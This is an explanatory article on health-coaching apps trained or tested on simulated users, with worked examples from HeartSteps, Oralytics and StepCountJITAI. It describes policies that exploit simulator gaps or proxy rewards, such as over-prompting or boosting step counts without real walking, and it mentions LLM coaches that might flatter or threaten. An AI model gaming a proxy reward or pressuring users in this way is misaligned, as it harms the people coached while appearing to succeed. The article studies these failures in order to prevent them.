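# How coaching policies exploit simulated users that lack realistic motivation

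## What does a coaching policy learn from a simulated user?

A software health coach prompts people during an ordinary day to do something for their health, such as taking a walk, brushing their teeth or skipping a cigarette. Many coaches, which researchers call just-in-time adaptive interventions, pick from a set of prewritten messages and decide only when to send one. Others use large language models to hold a conversation. Developers often train or test a coach on simulated users, programs that stand in for people, before any real person installs it. The resulting coach suits the simulated users. If they respond to the two-hundredth reminder exactly as they did to the first, constant reminders will look like good coaching.

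Health coaches that run on language models are now consumer products. Google began opening its Health Coach worldwide on 19 May 2026, starting with owners of Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices, as part of a subscription that costs $9.99 a month. The coach answers questions and sends unprompted nudges. Google (2026) reported in its New Zealand launch announcement that more than 500,000 people had given feedback on a preview version. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the coaches from wearable makers Oura and WHOOP among the early consumer uses of language models in health.

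Reception of Google's coach has been mixed. Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, collected complaints about long messages that were obvious or out of date, and reported that an October update had not satisfied everyone. That evidence is a few reviews and forum posts. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed a related activity in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, and found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Those reasons concern information, such as the meaning of a symptom or a lab result, so the figure does not show how many people a coach prompts.

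### One day with a walking coach

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk, and researchers have run four trials of it since 2015. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

The participant picks five times of day (roughly the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner), and at each one the program decides whether to send a walking suggestion. It uses the participant's location, the temperature, the number of steps over the past half-hour and over the whole of yesterday, how much activity around that time of day varied during the past week, and how much the participant has been using the app. It also keeps a running total of recent suggestions, which Liao and colleagues call the dosage. Each new suggestion adds 1 to the total, which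 shrinks by 5% between decisions, so a suggestion keeps about three-quarters of its weight after a day and a sixth after a week. If the sensors indicate that the participant may be driving, the program sends nothing. Otherwise it calculates a probability of sending a suggestion and chooses at random using that probability. The designers kept the probability between 10% and 80% so that the program would keep trying both options.

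If the coin comes up "send", a suggestion suited to the moment appears on the phone, and the wristband counts steps for the next thirty minutes. The program learns from the logarithm of that count, so a rise from 200 to 400 steps is worth about as much as a rise from 2,000 to 4,000. At night, the program runs the accumulated record through a statistical model to update its estimates of how much a suggestion adds to the next half-hour's walking in a given context and how much it reduces later walking by adding to the dosage. The next day, it is more likely to send a suggestion when the gain probably exceeds the later loss.

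The program's policy is the rule that turns its readings into a probability of sending. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy more generally as a rule that assigns a probability to every available action, given the current state and everything that happened before it. The reward is the number the program receives after each action, and a policy's return is its expected total reward.

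The horizon is the length of time over which rewards count toward the total. In a contextual bandit, the horizon is a single decision, so only rewards in the next half-hour count. Designers can also make later rewards count for progressively less by applying a discount factor γ at each step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions. For a coach that decides five times a day, γ = 0.9 amounts to looking two days ahead and γ = 0.99 to looking twenty. Liao and colleagues point out that a long horizon makes learning slow and noisy, and participants may lose interest before the program has learned anything. A coach that aims only at the immediate reward learns faster but may send too many suggestions.

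A walking coach is meant to improve health or build a lasting habit. The half-hourly step count is a proxy reward, a measured quantity used in place of those goals. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that rewards in this field are often short-term behavioural proxies, and that whether raising them improves long-term health is a separate question.

### Why developers simulate users, and how

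Few teams have the resources to choose a coach's design by testing the options on people. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, list 59, 60 and 79 participants for the second, third and fourth HeartSteps trials, with six to twelve months of coaching per person. The fourth trial ran from June 2020 to October 2022. Testing ten designs one after another at that pace would take more than twenty years. Changing the coach halfway through a trial doesn't solve the problem, because unplanned changes make the results hard to replicate, as Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*. A program that experiments on people can also harm or burden them, as Gazi and colleagues note in their survey, and it can drive them to delete the app, after which it learns nothing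 more from them.

So designers settle as much as they can beforehand. Liao and colleagues used data from the first HeartSteps trial, which gave walking suggestions at random to 37 sedentary adults over 42 days, to build a simulated population. They ran the algorithm on that population under a range of settings, including the discount factor, and kept the settings that earned the highest total simulated reward. The simulated responses thus determined how much weight the real coach would give to future rewards. If the simulated users had responded just as well no matter how many prompts they received, the procedure would have given no reason to consider future rewards.

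A simulated user is a set of equations, a model fitted to data, or a language model playing a role. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) uses a set of equations called StepCountJITAI, from earlier work by Karine and Marlin. It represents the user as a handful of quantities, including a habituation level and a disengagement risk that rise and decay at set rates, and a step count that serves as the reward.

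The HeartSteps population is an example of a model fitted to data. Xu and colleagues built a more elaborate one using diffusion, a method better known for generating images. They trained it on activity-tracker records from about 1,500 volunteers in a national health study, then on earlier HeartSteps trials. It generates a week of hourly step counts for an imaginary participant. Some developers resample instead of fitting a model, which means they find similar moments in the old data and replay what followed.

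A language model can play the user for a conversational coach. The developer writes a description of a person, such as a 50-year-old smoker who has tried to quit twice, and the model answers the coach's messages in character.

The reactions missing from a simulated user depend on how it was built. One built from equations has only the reactions its designers wrote into them. A model fitted to data can learn only the reactions in that data, so it cannot include resentment of a message that no trial sent. The national-study volunteers received no coaching, so their records show how people walk but not how they respond to prompts. Cleaning the data can also remove reactions. Gazi and colleagues advise against dropping disengaged participants, because the simulated population then resembles the people who stayed. A language model's behaviour in a role depends on its training as well as the role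 description, so a model told to play a reluctant smoker may not behave like one.

Matching real users' activity data is a weak safeguard against exploitation. Xu and colleagues compared their model with real participants on the spread of step counts, how the counts changed over time and how they differed between demographic groups. The model reproduced the patterns over time and between people better than simpler simulators did. A simulated user could match real ones on all these measures and still tolerate any amount of pressure.

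### The reactions that may be missing

Habituation is the weakening of a message's effect through repeated exposure. For example, people who move next to a railway line soon sleep through the trains. Burden is the attention each prompt takes from the user and the annoyance it causes. One survey email from a shop is no trouble, but a customer who gets one after every purchase will eventually unsubscribe. Unsubscribing is a form of disengagement, which in coaching means that the user stops responding to the coach or abandons it.

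Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom that feels threatened, often by resisting or doing the opposite of what someone urges. For example, a teenager is about to tidy her room when her father orders her to do it, so she leaves it as it is. Crowding-out happens when outside rewards or pressure cause a person to lose their own motivation for an activity. A man who likes baking for his neighbours starts charging them, and when the orders stop, he no longer bakes for pleasure. Both involve autonomy, which means acting for reasons one endorses as one's own and being free to choose otherwise.

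These reactions would affect a coach's data in different ways. The steps after each decision can be modelled as a baseline, which the person would have walked anyway, plus the effect of a prompt if the coach sends one. Habituation shrinks the effect towards zero. Reactance can make it negative, so that the person walks less than they would have without the prompt. Crowding-out lowers the baseline, but this may stay hidden while the payments continue. Disengagement ends the series. A simulator with a fixed baseline and a fixed positive effect includes none of these reactions, so the best policy under it is to prompt at every opportunity.

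Real data are already evidence against a fixed effect. In the first HeartSteps trial, the effect of a suggestion fell the longer people had been in the study, and Liao and colleagues found that a higher recent dosage appeared to be associated with a smaller immediate effect and lower rewards later. But the trial had only 37 participants, and step counts alone are not enough to distinguish habituation from burden.

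### What counts as an exploit

Write J_sim(A) for the return of policy A with simulated users and J_real(A) for its return with real ones, over the same horizon and with the same reward. Policy A exploits the simulator, relative to an alternative policy B, when all of the following hold:

- J_sim(A) > J_sim(B)
- J_real(A) < J_real(B)
- the reversal is due to a reaction that real people have and the simulated users lack.

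Suppose policy A prompts five times a day, policy B prompts twice, and each prompt always makes the simulated user walk 100 extra steps. Over 90 days, A produces 45,000 extra steps and B produces 18,000, so a developer who trusts the simulator picks A. Suppose real users respond just as well at first, but those under A mute the app after 20 days. A then produces only 10,000 extra steps, while B, which nobody mutes, still produces 18,000.

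In this example, B does not overtake A until day 50, so a real trial as short as the first HeartSteps study (42 days) would have shown A ahead by 10,000 steps to 8,400 and seemed to confirm the simulator.

The last condition in the definition excludes ordinary simulator error. If A had lost because five notifications a day drained the battery and the phone stopped recording steps, the simulator's error would have been about phones rather than motivation. One way to check the cause is to add the reaction that the simulated user is suspected of lacking, at a realistic strength, change nothing else, and see whether the ranking flips. The definition is also comparative, so a simulator can overstate every policy's return by half without creating an exploit, as long as it still ranks the policies correctly. An exploit doesn't require intent or even learning, since a developer who writes two policies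 by hand and keeps the one with the better simulated score can also end up with an exploit.

A coach with more possible actions can go wrong like this in more ways. The HeartSteps program could only send a message or stay silent, so it could get little wrong except the number and timing of its messages. A language-model coach can plead, argue, flatter or promise. Heydari and colleagues' research coach follows motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change, but an instruction to follow a style does not determine what further training on simulated clients would reward.

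A badly chosen reward is a separate fault that a better simulator can't fix, because the error is in what the developer chose to count. Wristbands count incidental hand movements as steps, so a coach that learned to suggest folding the laundry might raise the count without anybody taking a walk. A perfect simulated user would fold the laundry too, so J_sim and J_real would agree, but neither would measure how much people walk. Zhao describes the general case, in which a policy exploits something the reward omits while remaining mathematically optimal.

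In practice the two faults often combine. Suppose a coach that can pay people for their steps is tested on simulated users who return to their old level of walking when the payments stop. Real users may drop below that level, an effect called crowding-out that the simulator lacks. Some of them may also have given up swimming to earn more steps, and the policy's reward doesn't count that loss. Fixing only one fault still makes the payments look better than they are, because adding crowding-out to the simulator leaves the lost swimming uncounted, and changing the reward to count all exercise leaves crowding-out missing from the simulator.

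## Which motivational reactions do existing simulators include?

Of six simulators published between 2021 and 2026, several include habituation, burden or dropout, but none has rules for reactance or crowding-out. A simulator can also include a reaction but give it the wrong cause. In StepCountJITAI, the walking simulator built from equations, an annoyed user calms down after three more messages but not after three weeks without messages.

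### StepCountJITAI

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulated walker to study how coaching algorithms perform when they infer a user's situation incorrectly. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) is an open-source version of the simulator that adds random differences between users.

Once a day, for up to 50 days, the coach sends nothing, a generic message, or one of two messages tailored to the user's state. For example, one tailored message might suit a stressed user and the other a relaxed one. Each day the user is equally likely to be in either state, and the coach usually has only an estimate of which, so it can send the wrong message.

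Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the user's motivation: habituation, h, and disengagement risk, d. With the default settings, the four possible outcomes are:

| What the coach sends | Habituation h | Disengagement risk d | Extra steps that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | falls by 10% | does not change | 0 |
| Generic message | rises by 0.05 | falls by 10% | 50 × (1 − h) |
| Correctly tailored message | rises by 0.05 | falls by 10% | 200 × (1 − h) |
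| Wrongly tailored message | rises by 0.05 | rises by 0.4 | 0 |

The step formulas use the new value of h. The reward is the day's step count, which is almost entirely extra steps because the baseline is only 0.1. If d rises above 0.99, the user abandons the coach and all later rewards are zero.

These rules do penalise a coach for sending too many messages. If habituation starts at zero and the coach sends a correctly tailored message every day, the user walks 190 extra steps on the first day, 180 on the second and none from day 20 onwards, a total of 1,900. A correct message every other day produces about 3,300, because habituation partly fades between messages. Learning algorithms learn to hold back messages to some extent. In Karine and Marlin's main experiment, algorithms that plan ahead reached about 3,000 steps, while a simpler method called Thompson sampling reached about 1,500.

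But habituation does not affect disengagement risk. A user who receives a correctly tailored message every day stops responding by day 20 and still has not dropped out by day 50, after thirty useless messages. Only incorrectly tailored messages can drive the user away, so a coach that knows the user's state perfectly will never lose them, however often it interrupts.

The rules for risk are also strange in that generic messages reduce d but silence does not. Three wrong messages in a row raise d from 0 to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1, and the user leaves. This happens even if the coach sends them on days 1, 20 and 40 and is silent in between. If the coach instead sends three generic messages after the second wrong one, d falls from 0.8 to 0.58, low enough for the user to put up with another mistake. A real person who has had two irritating messages would probably prefer to be left alone.

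A coach could exploit this by sending generic messages to repair the damage from its mistakes. The policies trained by Karine and colleagues did not rely on this. When one of their algorithms had access to the uncertainty in its estimate of the user's state, it mostly sent nothing on uncertain days, presumably because a generic message leads to few steps and adds to habituation. Changing the default values might change this result.

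The equations do not include reactance or crowding-out. A wrong message produces the same number of steps as no message, so no message can reduce the user's steps that day. The messages have no wording, so a polite suggestion and a threat are the same action. The coach cannot pay the user, and adding payments would not be enough to produce crowding-out, because the baseline is fixed and cannot fall when the payments stop.

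Karine and colleagues chose the default values rather than estimating them from a trial, and they acknowledge that the simulator is limited outside the issues they built it to study.

### Simulators in which prompts cost nothing

*Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated runner built from psychological theory and real running records. Whether the runner goes out depends on how readily the idea of running comes to mind, how strong the urge to run is, and whether the time and weather are suitable. A notification brings the idea of running fully to mind, and the effect then fades by 20% an hour, so about half is left after three hours. The urge drops after a run and then recovers steadily.

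Wang and colleagues based the third part on data from about 406,000 runs that more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app logged between 2013 and 2017. They compared the conditions during those runs with general weather records, which showed when people like to run. The researchers had not prompted any of the runners, so they had to model the response to a notification from theory.

In the resulting simulator, every notification has the same effect on memory, so the hundredth works as well as the first. The runner never gets annoyed or deletes the app, however many notifications the coach sends. Wang and colleagues knew that real users would object, so they limited the coach to 14 notifications a week. Under that limit, the coach learned to spread notifications across the week, save them for good running conditions and send none after a run. It led to more runs than three coaches that sent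 the same number without regard to conditions.

The performance of a coach trained for 15,000 simulated weeks with no limit on notifications dropped sharply once the limit was imposed, which suggests that it had come to depend on sending more than the limit allowed. The experiment involved no real runners, so it cannot show how many would have left.

A weekly limit on notifications is a crude substitute for modeling their burden. Under it, 14 notifications count as harmless for everyone, and a coach below the limit still gains nothing by sending fewer. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* describes a similar precaution in a walking study, whose designers used simulations to choose rules that would keep notifications below a burdensome number.

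*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022) includes burden but attaches it to the exercise instead of the prompts. The simulated user is a physical therapy patient who weighs the effort of today's exercises against the distant prospect of a healthy shoulder. The patient can quit only on a day when they skip the exercises, with a default probability of 10%. The app can make the exercises feel easier, quitting feel worse, the future matter more or progress seem more likely. Each intervention has a fixed effect that lasts for one decision, so it doesn't weaken with repetition or cause lasting resentment.

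In this model, when the patient is far from the goal, the best policy is to make the exercises feel easier or quitting feel worse, for example by warning that a patient who quits will never regain full movement. A stronger warning can only make the patient more likely to exercise, and a strong enough warning always gets the patient to exercise. Shin and colleagues offered the model as a simple framework and listed interventions with lasting effects among the questions for later work.

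### Burden estimated from trials

Some designers have treated burden as a property of the user. As early as 2014, *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* included burnout from overly frequent messages in a simulation of text messages about taking medicine. More recent simulators estimate the strength of burden from trials.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, used data from a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. Their simulated patient has an engagement level x, which changes from one day to the next:

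x(tomorrow) = a·x(today) + b·(1 if the coach makes a recommendation) + c·(1 if the patient follows it) + noise

The probability that the patient follows a recommendation rises with x along an S-shaped curve. A negative b means that recommendations are a burden. A negative c means that following them is tiring, and a positive c means that it builds a habit.

Suppose that a is 0.9, b is −0.1 and c is 0, and that a fresh patient follows half of all recommendations. If the coach makes one every day, x gradually falls to −1 and the patient follows only 27% of recommendations. After a week without any, the patient follows 38%. The break helps this patient recover, as it would in life, whereas in StepCountJITAI it would not. But the model limits how far x can fall, so the patient always has some chance of following the next recommendation and never quits permanently. Pulick and colleagues also assume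 that the coach fully observes the engagement level through daily check-ins that the patient never misses.

The newest of the six simulators comes closest to modelling a person's own motivation. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) built it in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* to prepare a coach for ADAPT, a nine-month trial with people in cardiac rehabilitation. The coach's reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how people feel about being active. Activity suggestions can improve that score by making people look forward to activity and walk more. They can also lower people's opinion of the app, which later makes them less active and less positive about activity.

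There is little evidence for the harmful route. Liu and colleagues fitted the simulator to 28 people who had completed a 12-week trial, and they describe the signal for burden as weak. They therefore started with assumptions about the direction of its effects, which the data could then adjust. They initially assigned about 95% probability to recent burden reducing steps over the next four hours. Most psychologists would find that reasonable, but it means that the simulator's inclusion of burden is not independent evidence that suggestions wore these people out.

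Liu and colleagues also penalised any fit in which changes in a user's opinion of the app would reinforce themselves from week to week. The penalty keeps a 36-week simulation stable, but it also makes simulated users less likely to behave like real users who open the app less because they find it less useful, and find it less useful because they rarely open it.

### Language models as simulated users

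A language model playing a user has no update rules, so it could show any reaction that appears in its training text. Developers therefore have to test which reactions it does show.

*Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (Yun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of synthetic users that Google and the health company Verily built to test coaches. For the sleep coach, they took the age group, sex, sleep records and personality scores of 68 real people and had a language model add a main sleep problem, goals and obstacles. Each synthetic user exchanged ten turns with the coach, which identified the main problem in 89.7% of cases. For the diabetes coach, they created 200 users from the health records of real patients and gave each an obstacle to healthy living from a list of 21.

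Three human experts then read 25 diabetes conversations each, and found the simulated users consistent in 92% of cases and true to their assigned obstacle in all of them. In a second test, annotators compared these users with simpler ones that had only demographic details. They judged that the fuller users showed the correct obstacle better in 70% of 75 pairs, but found the simpler users slightly more informative. Experts who judged the sleep conversations also strongly preferred the fuller users.

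These ratings all measure whether a synthetic user has a believable problem and describes it consistently. A synthetic user could get the highest ratings and still accept every piece of advice, and language models playing users tend to be more agreeable than people. Yun and colleagues call the simulation of behaviour change an open question and mention real users who ignore advice or falsely claim to have followed it.

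Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested language models against 11,601 observations of real people from four earlier studies. In three of these, a program helped smokers prepare to quit by choosing a persuasive strategy, an activity, or whether to add feedback from a human. In the fourth, a program chose daily challenges for mental well-being. Each observation recorded the user's state, what the program did, how the user responded and the user's next state.

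Albers and colleagues described a state and an action to five language models and asked them to predict the rest, using ten wordings of each prompt. They then trained policies on the predictions and tested them on simulations built from the real data. These policies beat the worst or random policies in every study. Only Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, led to a policy that matched the best one learned from real data, and only in the study of human feedback, where the program had two options.

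The study of persuasive strategies is the most relevant to motivation. Its program could appeal to an authority, point to what other people do, ask for a commitment, help with planning or use no persuasion. The user's state included whether they wanted to do an activity and whether they felt they needed to. Only one of the five models predicted the responses better than simple guesses did. Human volunteers who made the same predictions did worse than a guess that everyone would put in the average effort. Both people and language models seem to find it hard to predict from a description how persuasion affects a person's motivation.

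Between 40 and 200 real observations per action, or 200 to 1,000 in total for five persuasive strategies, were enough to outperform every language model and the human volunteers. The five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Albers and colleagues doubted that better models would improve the results much, because the best ones already matched the volunteers. But the real data showed that better results than the volunteers' are possible, so the test is worth repeating with current models.

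### Why the same reactions stay missing

The table compares the six simulators. "Untested" means that a language model might show the reaction but that the published evaluation did not check.

| Simulator | Habituation | Burden | Reactance | Crowding-out | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepCountJITAI (Karine and Marlin) | Yes | Only from wrongly tailored messages | No | No | Yes, after wrongly tailored messages |
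| Runner (Wang and colleagues) | No | No, a weekly limit instead | No | No | No |
| Therapy patient (Shin and colleagues) | No | From exercise, not from prompts | No | No | Yes, but only on days without exercise |
| Office worker (Pulick and colleagues) | Not separate from burden | Yes | No | No | No |
| ADAPT participant (Liu and colleagues) | Not separate from burden | Yes, partly by assumption | No rule for tone, though a suggestion can backfire | No payments, but tracks feelings about activity | No, only skipped surveys and unworn wristbands |
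| Sleep and diabetes users (Yun and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Simulators fitted to data contain only the reactions in that data, which is one reason for the gaps. To estimate crowding-out, for example, researchers need data on people whose payments stopped and on a comparison group that was never paid. A study without payments cannot provide this estimate, however many participants it has.

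Slow reactions are also hard to detect in short studies. Suppose a coach's messages reduce a person's interest in walking by 1% a week. After 12 weeks, the loss is 11%, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of 28 people. After 36 weeks, the planned length of the ADAPT trial, it is 30%. A simulator that starts from 12 weeks of data and runs for 36 has to extrapolate the later weeks, when the loss is largest. Notification trials leave a similar gap. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports that notifications increased near-term use of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, but leaves open how to balance that gain against later disengagement.

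The ADAPT data may also lack some of the people who reacted most strongly. Liu and colleagues started with 43 people who had completed the trial and excluded eight because they had too little wristband or survey data. Zhao points out that a missing response can be a sign of disengagement, so some of the eight may have been tired of the app.

Researchers could ask participants more often whether the coach annoys them, but each survey is another interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in its model of a walking coach. The coach decides when to ask about a user's commitment to being active. Each question gives the coach better information now but may make the user less responsive later.

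## Why does a policy trained without burden send too many prompts?

A prompt can get someone to walk or brush their teeth now, but it can also make them less responsive to later prompts. A good coach sends one only when the immediate gain is larger than the later loss. If simulated users never tire of messages, the later loss is always zero, so the coach learns to prompt whenever it expects any gain.

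### The rule for sending a prompt

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, derive the rule from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the value of the situation it leads to. Write V for the most reward that the coach can expect to collect from a given situation onwards, and γ for the discount factor. The coach compares two totals:

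- prompting: expected reward now with a prompt + γ × expected V after a prompt
- silence: expected reward now without a prompt + γ × expected V after silence

Prompting is the better choice when its total is larger, which means that:

(expected reward now with a prompt − expected reward now without one) > γ × (expected V after silence − expected V after a prompt)

The left-hand side is the immediate gain. The right-hand side, which Trella and colleagues write as η, is the future value lost by sending the prompt. If a suggestion adds 150 steps this afternoon but reduces later activity by 200 steps over the following weeks because the user responds less to later suggestions, the coach should not send it.

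A designer can set η to zero in two ways. One is to use a contextual bandit, which counts only the reward from the current decision, so γ is zero. The other is to train on simulated users whose future is the same whether or not they receive the prompt. The two values of V then cancel out whatever γ is, so a longer horizon doesn't help. A realistic simulator doesn't help a bandit either, because the bandit ignores later losses.

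In both cases the rule becomes "send if the gain is above zero", and designers often assume the gain is always above zero. For example, Trella and colleagues built simulated users for whom a message could never immediately worsen brushing.

A bandit is a reasonable model when each decision concerns a different person, as when a trial assigns each new patient to a treatment. Gazi and colleagues point out that a bandit is unlikely to fit a coach that makes repeated decisions about the same person.

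### Fifty days of messages

StepCountJITAI's default settings are simple enough to work through by hand. A correctly tailored message adds 200 × (1 − h) steps, where h is habituation, which rises by 0.05 with each message and falls by 10% on each day without one. We assume that h starts at zero and every message is correctly tailored, and we ignore the tiny baseline.

Fixing h at zero removes habituation, so every message adds 200 steps. Over 50 days, daily messages add 50 × 200 = 10,000 steps, and messages every other day add 25 × 200 = 5,000. A developer using this simulator would choose daily messages.

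If we restore habituation and send daily messages, h is 0.05n after the nth message. That message therefore adds 200 − 10n steps, and the twentieth adds none. The total is 20 × 200 − 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4,000 − 2,100 = 1,900 steps.

With a message every other day, h loses a tenth of its value before each message. After the kth message, h is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^k), and that message adds 100 × (1 + 0.9^k) steps. The first message adds 190 steps, the second 181 and the twenty-fifth 107. Together, the 25 messages add 2,500 + 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^25) = 2,500 + 835 = 3,335 steps.

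Adding habituation alone to the simulated user turns a two-to-one advantage for daily messages into a 75% advantage for messages every other day. If real users habituate this way, a policy that messages daily is exploiting the lack of habituation in the original simulation.

The example also shows how η changes over time. Suppose a coach on the alternate-day schedule considers sending one extra message. Sending it on day 2 raises h after the day 3 message by 0.055, which reduces steps by 11 that day, by 9.9 on day 5 and so on. The table gives the result for three possible days.

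| Day of the extra message | Steps gained that day | Steps lost later | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 101 | +79 |
| 26 | 115 | 125 | −10 |
| 50 | 97 | 0 | +97 |

On day 2 the user is fresh, and the extra message is worth sending. By day 26 its harm slightly outweighs its benefit. On day 50 the loss from sending it is zero, but only because the simulation ends there. A real user still has the app on day 51, so a coaching policy given the date could learn to send too many messages in a simulation's last few days, which would be a mistake with real users.

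A bandit does badly here even with an exact model of the user's habituation, because it counts only the steps a message adds today and ignores how that message weakens tomorrow's. Suppose it sends a message whenever doing so would add any steps that day. It sends one on each of the first 19 days, then on two days out of every three for tiny gains, and finishes with about 2,120 steps. That is less than two-thirds of what the alternate-day schedule produces.

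### Why designers still use bandits

The designers of these coaches know about the problem. Liao and colleagues looked at five earlier health programs that learned while people used them, and found that only one, which set daily step goals for a week at a time, optimized for more than the immediate reward.

The main reason for ignoring a prompt's later effects is a shortage of data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this reason in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which describes an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. The app makes 140 decisions per person, two a day for 70 days, and brushing varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the app. To plan ahead, the program would have to estimate how each prompt changes the person's later behaviour, and with so little data the estimate could be so inaccurate that using it would be worse than ignoring the future.

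HeartSteps and Oralytics both try to avoid this problem by keeping a simple algorithm and adding a rough substitute for η. The two teams built the substitute differently, but both had to decide how quickly people tire of prompts. Some newer bandits model habituation and recovery directly.

### Do prompts wear off in real life?

The first HeartSteps trial, HeartSteps V1, supplied much of the designers' evidence. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a micro-randomised trial, meaning that the program repeatedly chose at random whether to send each participant a suggestion. Five times a day, the program sent a suggestion with a probability of 30%, or about 63 suggestions in 42 days for someone who was always available.

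Suggestions were sent at random, so the difference in steps between half-hours with and without one is a fair estimate of a suggestion's immediate effect. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, summarises the result as a 24% increase in average steps that was strongest at the beginning and did not last. It also describes DIAMANTE, a six-week study of students in which motivational text messages increased daily steps but had less effect over time.

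Habituation would produce a fading effect, but so could other causes. Everybody in HeartSteps V1 had the same 30% chance of a suggestion throughout, so the number of messages a person had received rose with their time in the study. The effect might have faded because the wristband was no longer new, or because the people who could easily fit in more walking had already done so.

Recent dosage gives better evidence that suggestions lose their effect. By chance, some participants received many suggestions in a given week and others received few, and suggestions had less effect after weeks with many. But Liao and colleagues tried several rates at which the memory of old suggestions might fade, and found a clear effect only when they assumed it faded slowly. Trying several rates makes it more likely that one will appear to matter by chance. The trial makes some loss of effect likely, but it gives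 only a rough idea of η.

### HeartSteps V2: a cost that depends on dosage

The second version of HeartSteps bases its substitute for η on the dosage, the running total of recent suggestions described earlier. In symbols, the dosage X changes like this:

X(t+1) = 0.95 × X(t) + 1 if the app sent a suggestion since the last decision

A person's dosage approaches 20 if they receive a suggestion at every decision point, and 6 if they receive one 30% of the time. Messages from a separate part of the app that encourages people to get up after sitting for a while also count toward the dosage.

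Every night the program estimates η, a penalty for each dosage level, by solving a simplified model of the user's future in which a suggestion can affect later walking only by raising the dosage. The next day, it calculates the probability that a suggestion's immediate effect exceeds the penalty at the current dosage, and sends the suggestion with that probability, within the 10% and 80% limits described earlier. If the penalty were always zero, the program would be an ordinary bandit.

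Liao and colleagues compared the program with a bandit on simulated users based on the 37 participants in the first trial. The program earned a higher total reward for 29 of the 37. The average improvement was equivalent to roughly 7% more steps in a typical half-hour.

The dosage cost may not explain all of that, because the program also had a better method than the bandit for separating the effect of a suggestion from ordinary variation in walking, and the comparison didn't test the two improvements separately. The simulated users also responded to dosage in the form the program assumed, so the test could not show what happens if real people tire of messages in some other way. And the simplified model has no way for a user to delete the app, so the dosage cost accounts for weaker responses but not the loss of the user.

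A pilot with eight people exposed two problems. One participant had responded strongly to suggestions and was receiving many. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the program did not start to cut back until about 16 July, some thirty decisions later. Another participant's estimated response fell below zero, yet the program kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%, or one to two a day. This happened because the estimate was uncertain and the rule depends on the chance that a suggestion works. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too many for an app meant for long-term use. They began revising the algorithm and proposed that it send fewer suggestions when there is little evidence of a benefit.

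Participants in the pilot also walked an average of 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision time than they had in a first week without the app. The pilot had no comparison group, and other parts of the app encouraged them too, so the figure can't show whether the program sent the right number of suggestions.

Later HeartSteps research has moved towards measuring engagement directly. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from HeartSteps II, a separate year-long trial with overweight adults in Southern California. The researchers selected ten participants, partly because each had less than 40% of their data missing. This makes modelling possible, but it probably leaves out people who grew tired of the app and stopped responding. For a planned fifth deployment, Gazi and colleagues show an early model that includes app engagement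 as a separate variable and uses the user's daily commitment to being active as the reward. A coach built on that model could react to signs that someone is losing interest, instead of inferring it from the number of messages sent.

### Oralytics: a penalty for recent messages

Oralytics works with an electric toothbrush that records how long people brush and whether they press too hard. The score for a session is the number of seconds of brushing minus the number of seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. In the 2022 design by Trella and colleagues, the algorithm learns from this score minus a cost, which applies only when it sends a message:

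- a cost of ξ₁ if the user has brushed well over the past week (an average above 111 seconds) and has recently received messages at more than about 50% of opportunities
- a cost of ξ₂ if the user has recently received messages at more than about 80% of opportunities, however well they brush.

Both penalties apply to a good brusher above the 80% threshold. The threshold is lower for good brushers because the designers believed that people who already brush well get annoyed by reminders sooner.

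They planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100 each. Since the unit is seconds of brushing, a message above the 80% threshold would have to add more than 100 seconds to be worth sending, and sessions in their data averaged only 78 seconds. For a good brusher, it would have to add more than 200 seconds, which is above the maximum score. These penalties would in theory nearly ban such messages, but their actual effect is more gradual because the algorithm fits a straight-line model to the rewards and cannot reproduce a sudden jump at a threshold.

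To choose the penalties for sending messages, Trella and colleagues needed simulated users who could tire of messages. Their simulator used brushing records from 13 people, none of whom had received any messages. The records supplied ordinary brushing habits, but the designers had to invent both the benefit of a message and how that benefit wears off.

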